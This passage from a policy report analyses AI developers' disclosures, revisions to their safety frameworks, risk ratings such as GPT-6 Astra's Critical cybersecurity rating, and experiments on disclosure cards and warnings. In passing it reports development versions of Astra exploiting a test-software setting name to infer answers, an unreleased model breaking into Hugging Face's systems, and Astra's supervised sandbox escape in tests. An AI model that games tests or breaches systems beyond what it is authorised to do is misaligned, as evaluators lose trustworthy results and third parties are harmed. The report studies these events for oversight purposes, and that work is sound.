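The Stanford index offers some indirect support. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly ten points. However, those companies knew they would be ranked publicly, which gave them a motive that a vendor in a private conversation lacks.

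Dialogue also requires a buyer who knows what to ask, and both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. It helps little with consumer products, since millions of users cannot each question the developer.

Better questions might also improve disclosure. In 2025 the Stanford researchers gave companies sample answers for the first time, and the disclosures became more specific and more uniform. Kuehnert and colleagues think the problem goes beyond open-ended wording. More precise questions would not reduce a vendor's fear of its competitors or give it information about the data another company used.

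The sample probably makes vendors look more forthcoming than they generally are, because everyone in it had already chosen to engage with a coalition that promotes disclosure. The vendor interviewees all worked for organizations with 200 people or fewer, so their worries may not match those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The rubric was not designed for this form, and the researchers had to decide which answers counted toward which score. They caution that a low score is not a sign of bad faith. The evidence that vendors saw the form as marketing comes mainly from the interviews, since promotional wording alone cannot establish a motive.

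### What a score for completeness leaves out

No published audit appears to directly compare launch posts with system cards for the same models. The *Atlas* program searches both kinds of document but pools the results, so a hazard can count as well documented when it appears deep in a system card and nowhere in the launch post. To measure the difference, researchers would have to list the main hazard findings in each system card and check which also appear in the company's promotional material.

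The audits measure whether information is present and usually how specific it is, but not whether it is true. In the Stanford index, a company earns the point for risk evaluation if it tests for risks before release and publishes the results at release, regardless of how well the tests are designed.

Companies rarely make it possible to check their results by rerunning the tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for a risk test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate scores. On a rubric that rewards detail, a vendor that invented a precise accuracy figure for a named dataset would outscore one that admitted it had done no testing.

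A high score can also reflect effort spent on the audit itself. IBM wrote nearly all its answers in the format of the Stanford researchers' samples. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could improve their *Atlas* grades by focusing on the most heavily weighted sections. Both practices are honest and may produce useful information, but a rising score would then overstate how much more open a company had become.

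These audits also did not test whether readers understood the documents. Experts or language models scored them, and Kuehnert and colleagues chose expert reviewers because procurement officials may lack the knowledge to judge technical claims. The first two editions of the Stanford index covered whether companies described risks in terms a layperson could follow, but the researchers judged this themselves, and the 2025 indicators do not include it. A 200-page system card could therefore earn nearly full marks even if most officials who read it mistook a precautionary classification for a finding.

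## How risk categories and thresholds have changed

Audits score what a company has published at one moment, but companies that rate their own models' hazards also write the rating scales and can change them later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks, so some old ratings no longer exist on the current scale and others use terms whose definitions have changed. To compare two models, a reader needs to know which framework version each rating came from.

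### OpenAI: from four levels to two

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which it labeled Beta and called a living document (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, including persuasion (the ability to change what people believe or do). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company had limited releases to models rated medium or below.

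The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has only two capability levels. A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

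The new labels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied, while the old release limit was based on risk. A company that once released nothing above "medium risk" can therefore release a model with "Critical capability" without contradicting itself, if it judges the safeguards good enough. Someone who knew only the two labels would probably think the company had drastically lowered its standards.

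OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is only partly convincing, since medium had been the highest level allowed for release. But release decisions depended on the line between medium and high, and OpenAI kept a similar line as the High threshold while dropping the distinction between low and medium.

A medium rating for cybersecurity in a 2024 OpenAI system card is closest to "below High" today, as is a low rating. If OpenAI reports that a later model is below High, readers can't tell whether the hazard has grown, shrunk or stayed the same compared with a 2024 model rated medium. A 2024 persuasion rating has no current equivalent. The "Preparedness Scorecard," where readers could find the ratings, is now called the Capabilities Report, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

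OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories it tracks after adopting five criteria for them. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would address the risk through rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn found experts divided over the decision.

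OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements, covers the related hazard of "harmful manipulation." It would therefore be misleading to say that OpenAI no longer assesses this kind of hazard.

OpenAI also split "model autonomy" into three categories. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the other two to a new list of research categories, for which it is still working out how harm could occur and how to measure it. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the same list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This move does not mean that OpenAI thinks the potential harm is small.

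*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, also criticizes the new levels as vague. Safeguards for High models must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the commentary says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two models can both meet this standard with quite different amounts of evidence.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. It appears not to have published a third version before releasing GPT-6 Astra the following month, so the model's ratings use the 2025 definitions.

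### Anthropic: from required safeguards to risk reports

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. The early versions paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing while competitors continued.

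Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic separates from its own plans. It then sets out a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on, and the rules for risk reports. Anthropic moved its notes on ASLs to an appendix. A reader who finds "ASL-3" protection mentioned in a 2025 document therefore needs the 2025 policy to find out what Anthropic had promised.

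Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. One was that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The other was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, argues against keeping such commitments when other developers do not follow similar ones. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone under some conditions.

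By July 2026, four smaller revisions had followed, at least one of which tightened oversight. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Google DeepMind and the missing "2x"

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of several companies' frameworks and identifies a change in DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." The revised wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates." DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

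The "e.g." meant that the old figure was an example, not a firm limit, but it gave outsiders a rough idea of what DeepMind meant by "substantially," and the years fixed the baseline. The new wording's "historical rates" could include recent years in which AI had already sped up the work. If progress ran at a rate of 1 in 2020–2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, the 2026 rate would be double the old baseline but only a third higher than the 2025 rate. DeepMind could then reasonably say that a model was below the new threshold when most readers of the old wording would have said it was above the old one.

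By contrast, DeepMind's next revision mostly strengthened its commitments. Zhu counts ten commitments that DeepMind strengthened between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and six that it weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

### How much of the change companies announce

Zhu wanted to know whether readers could learn about these changes from the companies' own accounts, such as changelogs and announcement posts. Zhu tried to collect every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions and looked for new commitments in each later version.

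A change is material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "must" with "may" is material, for example. Zhu classified a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The change was partly announced if the account only named the commitment or the group it belonged to, and silent if the account named neither.

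Zhu calculates two rates from these codes. With *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

For eight of the 12 pairs, the company published an account of its revisions. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. The strict rate, which also counts partly announced changes, is 64%. Zhu could not calculate a rate for the other four pairs, all from xAI, because xAI published no account of those revisions.

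The table shows the results for the three companies discussed above. The third column includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
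| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their most conspicuous changes but left out others. OpenAI's changelog lists the removal of the "low" and "medium" levels and the persuasion category. None of its 12 items covers the change to a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access," which survives in version 2 only as a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened the commitments that it alone would have had to keep, but did not mention that it had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

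Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to a little under half. It is therefore fair to say that companies mostly weakened what they had already promised, but not that the frameworks as a whole mostly got weaker. Neither figure accounts for how important each commitment was.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. By the strict standard, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu considers two explanations from research on organizations. The people who write a changelog may describe the revision as they understood it and overlook individual commitments, but that alone would not make weakenings harder to find than strengthenings. Organizations may also tend to tell outsiders more about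 what they have added than about what they have loosened, which fits the pattern better. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes.

Longer accounts were not clearly more complete. The strict rate was 70% for narrative announcements and 61% for itemized changelogs, but with eight pairs that difference could easily be due to chance. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less unannounced. Redlines mark every edit in the text but don't show which edits are important. Anthropic publishes them for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which goes further than existing legal duties to explain revisions.

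The exact percentages depend on judgment calls. Splitting one commitment into three can raise the rate when a company describes only the general change, so Zhu also counted by document section. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anthropic's Claude made the first pass at coding all 710 commitments, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. Further runs of Claude models served as the reliability checks, so Zhu was the only human coder. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

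Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, which affects the 64% figure but not the 30% figure. The 30% figure is also unsettled, because during the checks Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced, enough by itself to lower the lenient rate by about 21 percentage points.

Claude's involvement is also awkward because 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's two revisions. The coding did not obviously favor the company, whose version 3.0 was coded as having 56 weakened commitments and four strengthened ones. Zhu has released the materials for a human to repeat the coding. Until someone does, the safest conclusion seems to be that a large share of changes go unannounced and that weakenings are probably overrepresented among them. No comparable figure exists for other regulated industries, so nobody can say whether AI companies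 are unusually bad at announcing changes.

### "Cannot rule out"

A model's rating can be uncertain even when the framework stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards under a provisional classification, because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The threshold concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out that earlier models had crossed it, but could not do so for Opus 4.

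Provisional classifications make sense because safeguards have to be ready at release, while the experiments that would settle a model's classification, such as trials in a real laboratory, can take much longer. But a provisional classification may never be settled. More than a year later, Anthropic was still carrying a similar precaution over to Mythos 5.1.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

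A model meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them, without human help, in many hardened critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the system has extra protections against attack.)

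OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework is less clear about a model that only might be Critical. It forbids developing one without additional safeguards but does not mention a halt. In practice, on August 7 OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller ones continued.

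By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to go beyond "cannot rule out," and *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold. In the most important tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser and run commands outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then realized that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

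OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model final ratings of Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for general readers, says that "with the right tools and access," Astra can find unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it.

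This summary is a good plain-language version of the first condition, though slightly broader. "Well-protected" is looser than "hardened," and the summary leaves out the requirements that the systems be critical and the flaws be of every severity. These details matter when comparing OpenAI's results with an outside evaluation in the same system card. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

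The two sets of results need not conflict, because the targets and the time allowed may have differed. OpenAI's own tests are strong evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened systems. The claim that it can defeat "many" is more a matter of judgment, and the company withheld the product names to avoid helping attackers.

OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology is more tentative than its summary of ratings suggests. In the summary, OpenAI writes that it determined that Astra reaches High, but in the detailed section it writes that it is "treating" the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. Astra exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, but the company thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. On one of them, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and passed the 80% mark only because OpenAI counts refusals as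 correct, which raises the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution against underestimating a model that declines to answer, but it means the rating rests partly on questions that Astra did not answer and might have got right.

As with Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the summary presented a precaution as a finding. Only the body of the card explains that the "Critical" rating in cybersecurity is based on demonstrated attacks, while the "High" rating in biology is not based on comparable evidence.

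The classification applies to the model, but most customers cannot use all of its capabilities. OpenAI notes that its published exploit results reflect the access it gives to approved security users, not the default product. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. A customer who reads that Astra is "Critical" could overestimate what an ordinary subscription provides.

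In November OpenAI gave the same rating, Critical, to GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company had "raised" its classification from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These two ratings used the same scale for different models. Between a "medium" rating from 2024 and a "High" rating from 2025, both the scale and the model changed.

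### Learning or loosening

Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had models that came close to the higher thresholds, so some revision was to be expected. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then OpenAI had a model that might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

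Tests also become less useful over time. For Astra, OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for High cybersecurity capability because recent models had become too good at them. It also retired a biology test in which models had to pick out the one protein in five that would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told the models how many correct answers there were, but some development versions of Astra worked it out from the name of a setting in the test software. Keeping such tests would make results easier to compare over time but less informative.

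The learning argument also applies to promises. The person who led Anthropic's version 3.0 believes some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

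On the other hand, a commitment to stop at a certain point is only useful if it still holds when the company gets there. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it released Astra while the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise, and it did add safeguards and delay the release. But it had to decide what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release, which is the situation a framework is supposed to prevent.

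Competition can also weaken commitments at companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions provide some restraint, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

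Zhu's count does not settle the argument, because a weakening can be justified. Dropping a commitment to run a broken test would count against a company even if the change improved its assessments. Learning seems to explain the changes to tests better than the changes to promises. OpenAI gave specific reasons for retiring its tests, and for the two biology ones it published Astra's scores one last time so readers could see what they were losing. Companies have mostly explained looser promises in general terms. Better evidence would be a statement of how their current models would have been rated under the old text and what it would have required the companies to do.

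### Which statements survive a revision

Advertisements rarely have room to specify which version of a framework a risk rating is based on, and people may see them long after the company has changed its scale. The statements that stay accurate are mostly about what a model did, what the product does or what the company allows. Ratings belong in technical documents because the company can define them there.

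| What may change | Likely to stay true in an advertisement | Needs a version, date and definition |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a level | "The model can find security flaws in software." | "We rate the model medium for cybersecurity." |
| List of categories | "You may not use the model for political campaigning." | "The model is below High in every category we track." |
| Position of a threshold | "In our trial, engineers finished the task in half the time." | "The model does not substantially accelerate research." |
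| Test | "The model found two unknown flaws during testing." | "The model scored 100% on ExploitBench." |
| Provisional status | "We screen requests for help with biological weapons." | "The model has High capability in biology." |

The statements in the middle column still need evidence, and two of them are true only while the company keeps the rule or the screening in place. But the company can check whether it is still in place without consulting an old framework.

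When a company renames or removes a level, its technical documents should show the old label and definition next to the nearest new one, and the company should state if there is no near equivalent. A version number may not be enough to identify the definition, so readers also need the date and a copy of the old text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label, and the changes were material in two of them. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

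"Below High in every category we track" is the most misleading true statement in the table, because it becomes easier to make each time a company stops tracking a category. A system card should therefore list the categories dropped since the previous model, the last rating in each, and the document that now covers the hazard. OpenAI could do this for persuasion in two or three sentences.

A company that changes a threshold should give both wordings in its technical document and state whether the model reaches the threshold under each. DeepMind's change shows why a company should do this even when it believes it has only clarified the wording. In an advertisement, it is better to cite a measured result, such as time saved on a particular task, because that stays true wherever the company sets the threshold.

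Test scores are often no more durable than ratings, though they appear to be. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The figure is accurate, but the system card explains that OpenAI had updated the scoring in a way that slightly raised results, and that the score may be inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which is better evidence of what the model can do with new flaws.

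After releasing the system card, OpenAI corrected the results of a health test and added notes about updated alignment tests, both on September 22. It logs these edits by date at the top of the document, so anyone who quotes a score can tell which version of the card it came from. Launch posts and advertisements could at least name the version of the test and link to the card.

When a classification is provisional, the technical document should make that clear wherever it mentions the classification, including in the summary. For example, it can say "We are treating the model as High" instead of "the model reaches High." The document should also give the date and say what evidence would change the decision, as OpenAI did by pointing to laboratory studies. An advertisement can leave out the classification and describe its practical effects on customers, such as safety checks that may interrupt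 legitimate security work or features that require approval. Those effects are the same whether the company has found a dangerous capability or has only been unable to rule one out.

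## Experiments on AI cards, labels and warnings

Writing "We are treating the model as High" instead of "the model reaches High" helps only if readers notice the difference. Researchers have tested how readers respond to AI disclosures such as short cards, labels, confidence ratings and warnings, but few of these studies measured comprehension directly. Others measured preference, trust or behavior, and any of these four can change without the others.

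### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that most closely resembles the choice between a launch post and a system card. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, designed a card with the help of 12 people in three focus groups. The card uses short, mostly non-technical phrases to list an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy, along with its risk level under the EU's AI Act. The researchers compared the card with a longer report that had the same content.

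They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public selected to reflect the US population by age, sex and race. Each person wrote two emails, one using a card and one using a report. The emails concerned two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognizes customers' faces and a car park camera that reads license plates. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. Members of the public wrote to the organization running the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Participants chose which side to argue.

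Two of the paper's authors scored every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had used. A vague email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. An email scored 5 if it made a clear recommendation and backed it with varied arguments specific to the system being discussed.

| Result (report, then card) | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality, out of 5 | 2.17, 3.53 | 2.31, 3.59 | 1.91, 2.92 |
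| Arguments per email | 2.61, 3.53 | 2.95, 3.26 | 1.57, 2.34 |
| Time to read and write | 7:40, 6:05 | 9:55, 7:24 | 6:34, 5:26 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 59, 67 | 58, 69 | 49, 63 |
| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public using the card outscored developers and compliance experts using the report, although the tasks differed slightly. The card's advantage was about one point on a five-point scale, which is large for a change of format.

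The score measures how well people argued, not how well they understood. Someone can write a specific, well-organized email and still badly misjudge how dangerous a system is. Scores did not differ significantly between writers who supported the system and those who opposed it, so a good score is not evidence of a sound verdict. Bogucka and colleagues did not test what readers remembered or ask them how likely they thought each harm was.

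The scoring may also have favored the card. The scorers looked at context, recommendation, risks, safeguards and clarity. The card lists each risk next to its safeguards in a table, so a writer could satisfy much of the rubric by following the table. The result is good evidence that people can quickly find usable material in a card, but weaker evidence that they understood it. The two scorers also belonged to the team that created the card. Because they scored blind, favoritism is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though independent scorers would have been better.

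The experiment's results for a license plate camera may not apply to frontier models. The camera has one main use, and most people can imagine what might go wrong with it, while a frontier model has many uses and its developer may be unsure whether it has a dangerous capability. The card and the report also had the same content, so the experiment can't show what happens when a summary omits an important qualification. The summaries of Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards did this when they presented precautions as findings.

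Some participants had doubts about the card's brevity. One developer found it "a little simple" and suspected that something was missing from the big picture. A member of the public saw little use in filled-in boxes without explanations. Others preferred the report because it gave them more to put in the email. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports, especially where a company must prove it complies with a rule.

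### Shorter documents and trust

Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) tested longer and shorter AI model cards on non-experts. According to a summary by Bogucka and colleagues, readers found the longer cards harder to understand, but the shorter version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

Both results are about readers' impressions, and a reader can find a card clear and still misread it. The loss of trust would be an improvement if readers had trusted the AI too much to begin with. A better test would be to describe a safe system to some readers and an unsafe one to others, then check whether the short card helped them tell the two apart.

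In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about prototype labels modeled on the energy labels that European shops display on appliances. Each label summarized how well an image-recognition model performed and how efficiently it used resources. The interviewees also saw longer documents, including a research paper, a model card and a blog article.

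Interviewees welcomed the labels' simplicity. One software developer said it was like shopping for a washing machine and called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true." But the interviews also revealed misunderstandings and concerns about technical complexity. Fischer and colleagues conclude that a label has to trade simplicity against detail, and they suggest interactive labels that people can adjust to their needs.

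Trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer seemed. Interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify their own models or leave it to a third party. According to Fischer and colleagues, labels that vouch for an AI system's trustworthiness raised users' trust in one experiment, but another experiment found no evidence that they did.

These interviews mostly show what practitioners prefer, since 15 of the 16 interviewees had practical experience with AI. The labels didn't cover misuse or other hazards, and hacking ability is harder to grade than energy use because some buyers want it. Even so, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) already publish "nutrition labels" for chatbots that summarize how the models treat simulated users.

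### What "85% confident" means to readers

Research on chatbots that rate their confidence in an answer provides more direct evidence on comprehension. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with labels such as "high confidence" and "85%."

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

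A sample of eight people is too small to show how common each reading is, but it does show that readers can all want a piece of information and still misunderstand it. The misreadings matter because someone who thinks the AI has verified an answer has less reason to check it than someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that it is wrong.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much of a blood pressure drug to take. The answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw a confidence rating, source icons, or icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

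On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77, compared with 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence signal. They had trouble spotting errors, rating correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect.

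The researchers paired both high and low confidence ratings with right and wrong answers, so the ratings could not help anyone tell which answers were right. The experiment shows that a confidence rating slightly changes people's opinions, but not whether an accurate rating would help them. It also measured people's impressions, not whether they checked or followed an answer.

Trust fell most when people learned that an answer given with high confidence was wrong, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious ratings may be better. A company that plays down a hazard in a launch post might later lose trust in the same way, but only if readers find out.

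People may check AI answers less often than they say. In a separate survey of 1,000 US adults by the same team, about 95% said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time, and reading the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Yet Warren and colleagues also cite research in which people often did not check sources that they could reach by clicking a link. Layered disclosure depends on readers following such links, for example from a product page to a system card, so any qualification that would change a buyer's decision should probably be on the product page.

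### Warnings that lower trust

A warning can make people think less of a chatbot but leave them nearly as open to its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified.

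One group saw no warning, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong," and the strongest added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two stronger warnings in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful.

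| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

*Statistically significant.*

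The warnings lowered trust slightly but did not reliably make people less sure that they were right or more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection. One possible reason is that a warning appeals to people's deliberate judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Neither warning changed how understood people felt.

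The paper's title somewhat overstates the results. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 to 0.09, not much less than the 0.11 fall in performance trust, which counted as significant. The margins of error allow for a drop in that belief of up to about 0.2, so by the researchers' own rule, it remains unclear whether the stronger warnings had a meaningful effect on it. For willingness to repair the conflict, the researchers could rule out a meaningful benefit from the longest warning, but not from the one that mentioned only flattery. What people said they should do may also differ from what they did when they next saw the other person.

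Two other experiments found that trust fell without a clear change in influence. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers with the supporting evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the chatbot less when they used the interface, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which Spearing and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on AI as a source before people read false claims that an AI had written. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims influenced them about as much as before.

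### Warnings and what people do

Blanchard and colleagues separate three reactions that studies often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. Nearly all the studies they review measure the decision, but few directly measure suspicion or checking. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

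General warnings did poorly in the review. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice when making diagnoses.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result on one of two tasks. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

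A useful warning should make people reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice. Bo and colleagues measured this with a ratio, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

Suppose people follow 60% of an AI's good advice and 40% of its bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. If a warning reduces those figures to 45% and 30%, people rely on the AI less, but the ratio is still 1.5, so they are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the warning instead reduces only the share of bad advice they follow, to 30%, the ratio rises to 2.

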